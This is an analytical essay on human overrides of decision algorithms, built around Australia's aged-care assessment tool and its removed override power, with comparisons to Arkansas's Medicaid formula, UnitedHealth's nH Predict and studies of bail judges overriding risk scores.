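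The result is either no continuing home support, a place in a more basic programme, or one of eight Support at Home levels. When the programme began, level 1 was worth $10,731 a year and level 8 was worth $78,106, according to *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide by the care provider Trilogy Care. Moving from level 3 to level 4 added $7,730 a year. A separate algorithm determines how urgently the person needs the money.

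The law still names a human decision-maker, the assessment delegate. Senator David Pocock asked at the inquiry what the delegate was for, given that the delegate could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. On her account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. The older person then receives a letter with a summary of their needs and goals, a level and a quarterly budget (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program classifications and budgets*, 2026).

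### Notes that the algorithm does not read

Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields. Atkinson told the inquiry that the algorithm doesn't use these notes, because it would be impractical to. The notes help the assessor write a support plan, which describes the services the person could use, but the assessor writes it after the algorithm has set the budget.

A fact can be in the government's own file on a person without being one of the model's inputs. Suppose a woman's daughter helps her shower every morning, and the assessor notes that the daughter is moving overseas next month. Unless one of the fixed answers captures the move, the algorithm will treat the need as met. The note can shape the woman's care plan but can't increase the budget for it.

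Assessors who tried earlier versions of the tool told the department they valued the free-text fields. They presumably used these fields to record things the fixed answers left out, so the notes would be a good place to look for missing questions. Language models can now read free text, which weakens the argument from practicality.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool during a small trial in 2022, in which actors played older people. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department promised in early guidance to keep that power. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided, in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove it. But in the last days of October 2025, just before the programme started, the department was still preparing to tell assessment organisations about the decision.

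The department based its explanation on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which lists the criteria for each funding level. Officials advised that the section does not allow any level other than the one the algorithm produces. By April, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) already had a division on classification levels and criteria.

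Some overrides remained. Assessors may still depart from the algorithm to recommend:

- the Restorative Care Pathway, a short period of help to regain abilities
- the End-of-Life Pathway, for people in their last months
- transition care after a hospital stay
- residential care, whether permanent or for a short respite.

All of these move a person out of continuing home support or add something temporary. None lets an assessor move someone from level 3 to level 4. Louisiana's law is similarly lopsided, since it lets the parole board depart from a low score but not a moderate one.

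The department's prepared answers for assessors made no exception for First Nations people, although they recommended culturally appropriate tests. Officials asked about hardship or other extenuating circumstances were to describe the algorithm's three layers and explain that people with similar characteristics and needs would receive the same funding. That response addresses fairness between people with the same inputs but doesn't help someone whose circumstances are missing from the inputs.

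The software kept its override button, which prompts assessors for a reason. The department planned to monitor the button's use and to contact organisations whose assessors used it outside the permitted cases. It could have let assessors record the level they thought correct, without any effect on funding, to learn how often they disagreed with the algorithm, in which direction and why. Instead, officials could not tell the inquiry how many times delegates had challenged a result.

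### Inconsistent assessors and unspent money

The government had reasons to distrust assessors' discretion. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the inquiry that people with similar clinical needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of the home-care packages that assessors approved were at level 4, then the highest of four levels, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Differences in health may explain some of that gap, but it is very large, and the first section's evidence on inconsistent experts makes Pugh's explanation plausible.

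His other argument was that people in the old programme had built up about $4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, an article critical of the IAT, puts the balance at $4.2 billion, or around $14,000 a person. This is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they can't find a provider with available staff or are saving for a worse year.

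Neither argument justifies a complete ban. Under the old system, assessors chose every level themselves. Letting them occasionally depart from an algorithm, with a written reason, would preserve most of the consistency. But probation officers' written overrides mostly failed to improve predictions, and Australian assessors might do no better.

It would be harder to find out in home care whether the assessor or the algorithm is right. A parole score predicts an event that later happens or doesn't, but no later event proves that a person should have had level 5. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support those people would need, and no studies have tested how well the tool's results predict the services people use or what happens to them. If the standard came from expert judgement, an assessor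 who disagrees with the algorithm is not obviously wrong. Researchers could compare the results with later falls, hospital admissions and moves into residential care, though these also depend on the services people receive.

Open Forum adds that each of the 11 clinical instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound. They can, particularly when a small error pushes someone across a cut-off. But errors in separate tests can also cancel out, so we can't judge how wrong the final level is by counting the instruments.

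### What the 22,002 trial assessments tested

Officials often defended the algorithm by saying it rests on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing collected the 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The department released that review with its internal emails.

Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were fit for building a system that would work alongside human funding assessments, and did not review the modelling. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding, and it treated the possibility that a person would still make the final decision as an important limit on its opinion. The firm did not assess whether the system would be good enough to replace that person, so it neither endorsed nor rejected the government's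 later move to do so.

The review also found little data on some conditions. The scales for incontinence and the one for depression in older people were each completed by fewer than 3% of participants (fewer than about 660 people). Taylor Fry thought most participants probably did not need them. Very few participants took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that the tests were important. Even a large sample can include too few people with a particular problem, and a designer most needs data on those people to set a weight.

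HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) reports that parliamentary hearings revealed nobody had trialled the final version of the algorithm before the launch. This is compatible with the department's figure because the trial tested questions and collected answers, which the department then used, along with later answers, to develop the algorithm.

### What internal reviews can show

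An older person who disagrees with a level can ask the department to review it within 28 days. By early June 2026 there had been 989 requests for review since the launch, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about ten times as many a month. The department had finalised 606 of them, and Liao lists these outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
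| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not listed | 65 | 11% |

Of the decisions the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 59%. In an earlier count, which officials gave the Senate inquiry, 24 of 181 finalised reviews (13%) led to a different decision. That count does not separate out withdrawn requests, so the fairest comparison is with the 22% in the later count.

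These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate, because people who are content with their level rarely ask for a review, so reviews overrepresent mistakes. Many people with a wrong level may also never ask for one. HelloCare reports that the government cites the low number of reviews as evidence that the system works well, while others in the sector think older people and their families find the review process unfamiliar and difficult. The figures do show that a noticeable number of decisions did not hold up on review.

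The review figures don't show how many of the changes involved facts outside the questionnaire. The criteria that bind a delegate presumably bind a reviewer too, so a successful review would usually mean that somebody had found a wrong or missing answer. A person who had answered everything correctly, but whose decisive circumstances the questionnaire didn't ask about, would gain much less from a review.

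### Seventy-one people with motor neurone disease

The most discussed cases concern motor neurone disease, a terminal illness that gradually takes away the ability to walk, speak, swallow and breathe. People live for an average of 27 months after diagnosis. MND Australia's *MND data raises questions over Government claim of fairer aged care assessments* (2026) describes 71 assessments of people with the disease between November 2025 and April 2026. The results covered every level of support, from the basic programme to level 8. The tool placed 60% at level 4 or below and 31% at level 7 or 8.

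MND Australia, an advocacy body, presents this spread as a reason to doubt that the tool treats people consistently. The spread alone is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the published figures do not separate people by stage of disease. Someone diagnosed last month may still live almost independently, while someone in the second year may need help with everything. The organisation's state associations also collected the cases themselves, and families with disappointing results may have been more likely to come forward.

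The low levels are a more serious problem than the spread. An assessor can enter the diagnosis, but a snapshot of present abilities can miss how fast the person will lose them. MND Australia reports that needs can change dramatically within weeks, and that some assessments failed to keep up with serious deterioration. In October 2025, people waited an average of 53.5 days for an aged-care assessment outside hospital, according to the Australian National Audit Office. That is about a fifteenth of the average time a person with motor neurone disease has left at diagnosis, so a level that was correct when assigned could be badly wrong by the time the person was reassessed.

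This case passes most of the tests for a justified override. Neurologists can confirm the diagnosis, and its strong link with growing need is well known. But the diagnosis bears on the care someone will need over the coming months, whereas the questionnaire mostly measures what they need now. An assessor with an override could adjust for this each time. Because the same decisive fact keeps recurring, it would be better to change the rule for everyone with the disease.

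The government did part of this in early June 2026, when it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Like one of Meehl's "stop" items, the diagnosis alone now decides how soon people get their money, but it doesn't affect how much they get. MND Australia welcomed the pathway and pointed out that faster access to an inadequate budget solves only part of the problem. The pathway also doesn't help people with other diseases that advance as fast.

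### Changing the inputs instead of the result

Until 29 June 2026, assessors could not edit an assessment after finalising it, even if they noticed a mistake. From that date, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, delegates could send an assessment back for amendment. The assessor corrects or adds information, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate sees both the old and new results.

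Letting assessors fix their entries is the right remedy for a wrong input. It makes sense if poor results come from the way assessors fill in the tool, as the department had been claiming, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. But it doesn't help when no question covers the relevant fact. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the IAT, called it "a potential workaround" that would save the department from admitting a problem.

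It also makes it easier to enter false answers, the danger that Cohen and colleagues saw in banning overrides. An Australian assessor who is sure that a woman needs level 5 now has a second chance to change "with some help" to "completely unable". If assessors do this often, the department's data will show growing agreement between people and the algorithm, and later versions of the algorithm will learn from false answers. The pairs of old and new results could help detect this if somebody checks which answers changed.

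### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the promised review route

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the matter in April 2026. At first the office examined complaints, not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners called human oversight, transparency and review essential.

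The Ombudsman's report appeared on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), it found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that its public information did not adequately explain how answers turn into results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. One was to give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to business rules and algorithms. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

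The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in one of the released emails that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are defensible, because the algorithm is simple enough for an expert to follow, but the Aged Care Rules set out only its first two layers. They leave out the regression equations, the formulas that give each compounding factor a weight. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was unclear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result. That is a reasonable test of whether the publication is enough, because someone who can reproduce a result can also see which answer produced it.

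The investigation supports the conclusion that there was no power to correct the algorithm's errors, but it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people received wrong ones. The department answered that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm, as had the 2023 trial. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

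Three current proposals would let people depart from the algorithm, with different thresholds. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The opposition's bill, which Senator Anne Ruston introduced in June 2026, would let qualified assessors vary results they judge inaccurate. It would also require decision letters to explain how the tool and professional judgement contributed, and would give a right of reassessment to anyone assessed since the launch who believes the algorithm's result was wrong. The government prefers a review process for exceptional circumstances and expects it to open in January 2027.

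The bill has support in the Senate. The online petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says the Senate has passed it and the government is blocking it, though a campaign page is a poor source for the state of legislation. In November 2026 a Senate committee called in its interim report for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports the committee's finding that flawed scoring delays care and forces vulnerable people into hospital or residential care too early. He adds that an override would not fix the scoring. The government has separately promised an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027.

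The government's narrow route is closest to the advice of Grove and Meehl, who wanted experts to overrule a formula only in clear-cut cases. Its value will depend on details such as who may start a review and how long it takes. An assessor who could act on the day of the visit would help a person with a fast-moving disease far more than a panel that answered after three months. A broad power like the one in the bill would be quicker, but might bring back some of the inconsistency that Pugh described. If assessors had to record each override and its reason, the department could at least measure the inconsistency.

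### The Arkansas formula and the missing foot

Arkansas had a similar dispute a decade earlier. In 2016 its Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people on low incomes, began to use a formula to set the weekly hours of home care for elderly and disabled people. Nurses had previously set the hours at their own discretion. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Small differences in a few answers could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month.

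One of the formula's inputs was whether a person had foot problems. An assessor reportedly recorded that an amputee had none, because the foot was missing. The entry was literally true, so an official checking the form for mistakes might well have passed it. A nurse with authority over the person's care hours could have ignored the answer. But the form's designers could also have foreseen amputation, which is common among elderly people with diabetes, and a better question would have helped every amputee in the programme.

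Lecher also described a fault in the software, which did not account properly for cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people. A nurse who restored one client's hours would have left the others with the same error. The error came to light because Legal Aid of Arkansas went to court and obtained an explanation of the formula. In 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the formula because officials had not followed the required rulemaking procedure. The decision did not settle whether nurses or the formula allocated hours better, and the state later adopted a different assessment system.

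### Staff under pressure to follow nH Predict

A formal right to depart from a forecast does little good if employers punish people for using it. In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's own health insurance for older people. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, developed nH Predict to forecast how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with records of earlier patients. UnitedHealth maintains that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

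Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT in 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. Employees who departed from the target risked discipline. Individual recoveries vary much more than these targets allow. A patient who catches an infection in the second week may need far longer than someone with the same age, diagnosis and home circumstances. The employee handling the case may know about the infection even though the original forecast did not include it, but a tight target pressures the employee to disregard such facts.

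In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the tool had a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That figure has the same weakness as the Australian review figures, but to a greater degree, because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two claims about breach of contract continue. The plan's documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the families could argue that UnitedHealth had broken that promise by letting the software decide. The judge did not rule on whether it had.

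The Medicare rule on individual circumstances has applied since January 2024. It requires these insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary by considering each patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In guidance the following month, the Medicare agency explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but must look at the patient's condition before ending nursing care and may not rely on the prediction alone. The clinical notes are similar to the free-text notes that the Australian algorithm does not use. But the rule does not forbid insurers from judging staff by how closely they follow a forecast, and an employee with a 1% target may read the notes and still find no reason to depart from the forecast.

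## Judges who override bail risk scores

American judges can reject a risk score without the threat of discipline that staff faced for departing from nH Predict. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment or regular check-ins, demand money bail, or order detention. Many courts first give the judge a risk score and a recommendation, but judges often don't follow the recommendation.

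### What a bail score predicts and what the judge sees

A bail score predicts pretrial misconduct, which usually means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. It does not measure guilt. Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known scores. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that its inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. The PSA rates the risks of missing court and of a new crime from 1 to 6 and adds a yes-or-no warning about violence. Each jurisdiction then uses its own rules to turn these ratings into a recommendation.

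Kentucky's score from 2011 to 2013 was a checklist of twelve questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces it. A defendant with another case pending got seven points. A history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address held for at least a year each added two. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high, so a pending case alone was enough for a moderate rating.

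Judges often have only a little more information than the risk score uses. In four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges decide from a file without seeing the defendant or hearing a lawyer. The file contains the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always by the arresting officer, and the judge can look up criminal records online. In a large mid-Atlantic city, judges receive a report that also gives the defendant's race, gender, address and telephone number. A pretrial officer can add warnings. In one report on a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children, the officer warns of mental illness that may prove harmful. Judges there generally make up their minds before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes, and they typically ask the defendant nothing.

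A bail judge is much less likely to notice a decisive fact outside the model's inputs than an Australian assessor who spends hours with someone. Homelessness and mental illness are outside facts, but neither settles whether a person will come to court. Judges do learn of some decisive facts. If another authority has placed a hold on a defendant, for example, that person will stay in jail whatever the bail judge decides, so a forecast of misconduct after release is irrelevant.

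### Why overrides are hard to grade

Suppose a score recommends detention for 100 defendants and a judge releases 54 of them, 12 of whom miss court or get arrested. The other 46 stay in jail, so nobody finds out what they would have done if released. We therefore can't tell from the records whether the judge skillfully picked out the 46 most dangerous people or did no better than choosing at random.

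This is the selective-labels problem, which also weakened the study of Pennsylvania's parole board. When a judge overrides a recommendation, a mistake can become visible if the judge releases the person but not if the judge jails them, because a person in jail has no chance to prove the judge wrong. McKay points out that this may push judges towards harshness.

Researchers cannot solve the problem by making cautious assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved. In the mid-Atlantic city, between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether one assumes that all of these defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

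Judges also differ in how much risk they will accept. A judge who releases 95% of defendants will probably see more misconduct than one who releases 75%, even if both are equally good at judging which defendants are risky. Some overrides therefore reflect a disagreement about values, not facts outside the model's inputs.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed both difficulties. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in the mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for the about 16% of cases with the highest risk of a new arrest, and release for the rest, usually with regular check-ins.

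For each judge j, the study compares two misconduct rates:

Δⱼ = Mⱼ − Mₛ₍ⱼ₎

Mⱼ is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Mₛ₍ⱼ₎ is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. For a judge who releases 80%, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm gets a Δ of zero, however strict or lenient the judge is. A positive Δ means that a larger share of released defendants missed court or were arrested again under the judge's ranking than would have under the algorithm's.

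Court records give Mⱼ directly but not Mₛ₍ⱼ₎, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed. The researchers estimated Mₛ₍ⱼ₎ using the court's rota. Judges cover shifts around the clock, and within a given shift and period, which judge gets which defendant is nearly random, so every judge faces roughly the same mix of people. If one judge released everybody who scored below some cut-off, the misconduct rate among those people would be a good estimate for all defendants below that cut-off, including the ones other judges jailed.

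Few judges release everybody, so the researchers extrapolated. For each cut-off, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a straight line and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those with a recommendation of release. The estimates across cut-offs formed a curve that shows how the algorithm would have done at any judge's release rate. Finally, the researchers corrected for chance, since some judges had only about a hundred cases and could look good or bad by luck.

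### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, the two kinds of override were about equally common, at roughly 10% and 9% of all cases. In federal probation, by contrast, officers used almost all their overrides to raise someone's risk level.

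On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% shares and also conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

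The 90% figure has a standard error of 6 points, so a large majority of judges very likely did worse than the algorithm. The comparison with chance is the study's most striking result but one of its least precise. The lottery figure has a standard error of 14 points, so anything from about 41% to 97% is plausible.

Among the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, more than the 14.7% the study estimates for all defendants. The difference is barely larger than the standard error of the estimate, so it is weak evidence that releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate. Releasing everybody would also have increased total misconduct, from about 132 cases per 1,000 defendants to 147, because more people would have been free.

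The study evaluates each judge's decisions as a whole, so a judge who did worse than the algorithm may still have made some excellent overrides. The official in the first section, for example, catches 18 broken legs but makes 100 needless overrides. The results are a good reason to doubt a typical override by a typical judge, but they don't rule out that some of the 90% noticed something decisive.

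### What the better judges do differently

To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into a stronger and a weaker group. They counted a judge as strong unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge was worse than the algorithm. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm in the stronger group and 3.5 points higher in the weaker one.

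The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, perhaps because police work rewards quick decisions. With only 62 judges, though, that difference could easily be due to chance.

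The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. Both imitations did slightly worse than the algorithm, by about the same amount. The stronger judges did better than their imitation, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the groups differ in how they use private information. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers had sorted the judges by the same outcomes, and judges who were merely lucky would also beat their imitation. But luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half quite well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

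It is less clear which facts the stronger judges use. The researchers asked judges to rate how much each of 19 factors mattered when deciding whether to demand money bail, and 28 replied. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, and less to race. With so few replies, both differences are of borderline statistical significance. The court records partly fit the survey. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people for whom a pretrial officer had recorded an aggravating factor, although this did predict misconduct.

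But these facts explain little of the difference between the groups. Adding the contents of the pretrial reports to the researchers' imitations explained about 1.0 of the weaker group's 3.5 points and almost none of the stronger group's advantage. This is puzzling because the judges mostly decide from those reports. Perhaps the best judges notice something in the charge descriptions that the researchers did not code, or learn something in the short hearing.

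A defendant's finances are a special case because knowing them does little to improve the forecast of misconduct, but helps the judge see whether a bail order will lead to release or detention. A judge who sets bail at an amount the family cannot raise may jail a low-risk person without meaning to. The study counts people who cannot pay their bail as detained. The algorithm has no input for finances, and the weaker judges, who used money bail about 10 percentage points more often, did particularly badly when they set it.

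The stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. Their success, like that of Georgia's parole officers, may therefore come partly from better supervision rather than better prediction. The bail study does not fully separate the two.

### How one shocking case affects the next defendants

Private information also includes things that have nothing to do with the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of somebody arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In the judges' next four shifts, their release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 points before returning to normal. Weaker judges accounted for the drop, while stronger judges' release rates hardly changed.

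Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one percentage point for white defendants. Most of the additional people detained were ones the algorithm had rated low-risk. Misconduct among those released did not noticeably fall, although it should have if the judges had learned something useful.

Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, suggests in a footnote to her own work on bail that judges may instead be responding to closer public scrutiny after a notorious crime, which makes a lenient decision that goes wrong more damaging to them. If so, they may not have changed their minds about the defendants. Either way, the judges made these overrides without a relevant outside fact, though they could still record a respectable reason for each one.

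### What would undermine the 90% figure

The method assumes that the rota spreads defendants evenly among judges, and the researchers found that recorded characteristics were balanced. It also assumes that the straight lines remain reliable up to a release rate of 100%, where there may be no data. If the last few people whom even lenient judges refuse to release are exceptionally dangerous, the lines will make the algorithm look too good. In one check, the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, then tried both best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone else. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

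The comparison also assumes that judges are pursuing the outcome the study measures. The law in this city requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but some may care much more about violence than about missed court dates. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gave 91%. A judge might instead accept more misconduct to treat racial groups more equally. But the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer by the study's measure, so this trade-off cannot explain why the others did badly.

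The most serious remaining weakness is probably the assumption that a defendant's conduct doesn't depend on the terms of release. This matters less for the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm, since conditions that improve defendants' conduct would make judges look better than they are. But it matters a great deal for the 10% who did better, because their record may show either that they can recognise decisive facts or that they know which defendants need a treatment programme.

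### Kentucky added a recommendation to an existing score

Judges in Kentucky already had access to defendants' risk levels when, in June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate level. Because the scoring stayed the same, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, had an unusual chance to study the effect of a recommendation separately from the effect of a prediction.

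In Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones the judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describes the case, and the judge decides on bail in a few minutes. Under the new law, a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Judges could already learn the risk level, so their decisions should not have changed if recommendations mattered only for the information they contained.

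Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law increased that share by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half. There was no similar increase for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. Albright also compared people just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. Before the law, defendants with a risk score of 13 were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those with a score of 14, and this gap grew to 12.7 percentage points afterward.

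The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the rest, she concludes that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

She suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point to the legislature. This is plausible, and it fits the fact that mistaken releases are more visible than mistaken detentions, but the data do not rule out every alternative. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or preferred not to give a reason for overriding the recommendation. Any of these motives would increase releases without anyone learning more about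 the defendant.

The law's effect may not have lasted. In the first months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). In the first major study of the Kentucky law, published in 2018, the economist Megan Stevenson found that bail-setting changed considerably, but the number of people who got out of jail rose only slightly and judges drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased a little. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider literature and concludes that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

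Kentucky also shows that override counts can mislead, because they depend on where the law sets the cut-off. A judge who demanded money bail from a low-risk defendant in May 2011 was making an ordinary decision, but by July the same decision counted as an override. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, so the law recommended release without money bail for far more people than judges had been releasing that way. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing practice. The override rate would then have been much lower with the same score and the same judges.

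### The randomised trial in Dane County

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received the PSA's scores and recommendation in randomly selected cases. They chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets a defendant go without paying. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data.

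Randomisation helps with selective labels. The researchers call it a mistake to demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe such a mistake directly. But because chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA in each case, both groups of defendants should contain the same proportion of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 defendants get a signature bond and stay out of trouble when the judge doesn't see the PSA, and that 620 out of 1,000 do when the judge sees it. The researchers can then calculate that the judge needlessly demanded cash from 20 fewer people in the second group, without knowing who those 20 are.

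The analysis found that judges who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it slightly more often, by about 5.6 points, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The PSA also did not make them better at choosing which recommendations to reject. An earlier analysis of the trial, published by Kosuke Imai and others in 2023, also found little overall effect on decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the county had always followed the PSA. The trial had no group whose bail was set by the PSA alone, so they calculated the best and worst possible results. The range was fairly narrow, because judges had demanded cash despite a recommendation of a signature bond in less than 10% of cases. Following the PSA would have produced worse results than the judges' decisions, mainly by demanding cash from many more people who would have stayed out of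 trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also produced worse results. The version they published in 2025 reaches the same conclusions.

This result is compatible with the mid-Atlantic study because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. The Wisconsin study evaluated the PSA's recommendations as they stood, and these were stricter than the judges' decisions. In cases that judges decided without seeing the PSA, it recommended cash bail about 36% of the time, while the judges required it about 25% of the time. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so a stricter rule was almost certain to require cash unnecessarily more often when the researchers used new violent crime as the outcome. The PSA may have ranked defendants at least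 as well as the judges did and still performed worse because the county had set the cut-off for recommending cash bail too low.

If so, the judges' overrides did some good by correcting a cut-off, which would not require special knowledge of individual defendants. The county could have made the same correction for everybody by changing the rule that turns scores into recommendations.

### What an override rate alone can show

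Wisconsin's override rate is also directly comparable with the rates in the mid-Atlantic city and in Utah, where Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial of the PSA. The Wisconsin and Utah rates are for judges who saw the recommendation.

| Place | Overrides of recommendations to release | Overrides of stricter recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | 11% | 48% |
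| Four Utah counties | 72% | 16% |

The override rates in the first two rows are almost the same. Yet most judges in the city would have seen less misconduct by defendants if they had let the algorithm choose whom to release, while in Dane County, following the recommendations would have made decisions worse. An inspector could not have detected this difference from the override rates alone.

These rates also don't measure how much judges respond to a recommendation. In the Dane County cases where judges never saw the PSA, their decisions differed from its recommendation 30% of the time, compared with 24% when they did see it. Judges decided much as they would have without a score, so most of the apparent overrides would have happened anyway.

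Utah's judges used the same PSA scores as Wisconsin's but departed from the recommendations mostly in the other direction, demanding cash bail where the PSA system recommended release. The judges may have been needlessly harsh, or the local rules may have been too lenient, but we can't tell which from the override rate. Imai and colleagues add that the PSA predicts only what a defendant will do if released without bail, not what difference cash bail would make. For some defendants it would make none, because they would stay out of trouble either way or offend either way. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because bail would change nothing accepts the forecast but rejects the recommendation.

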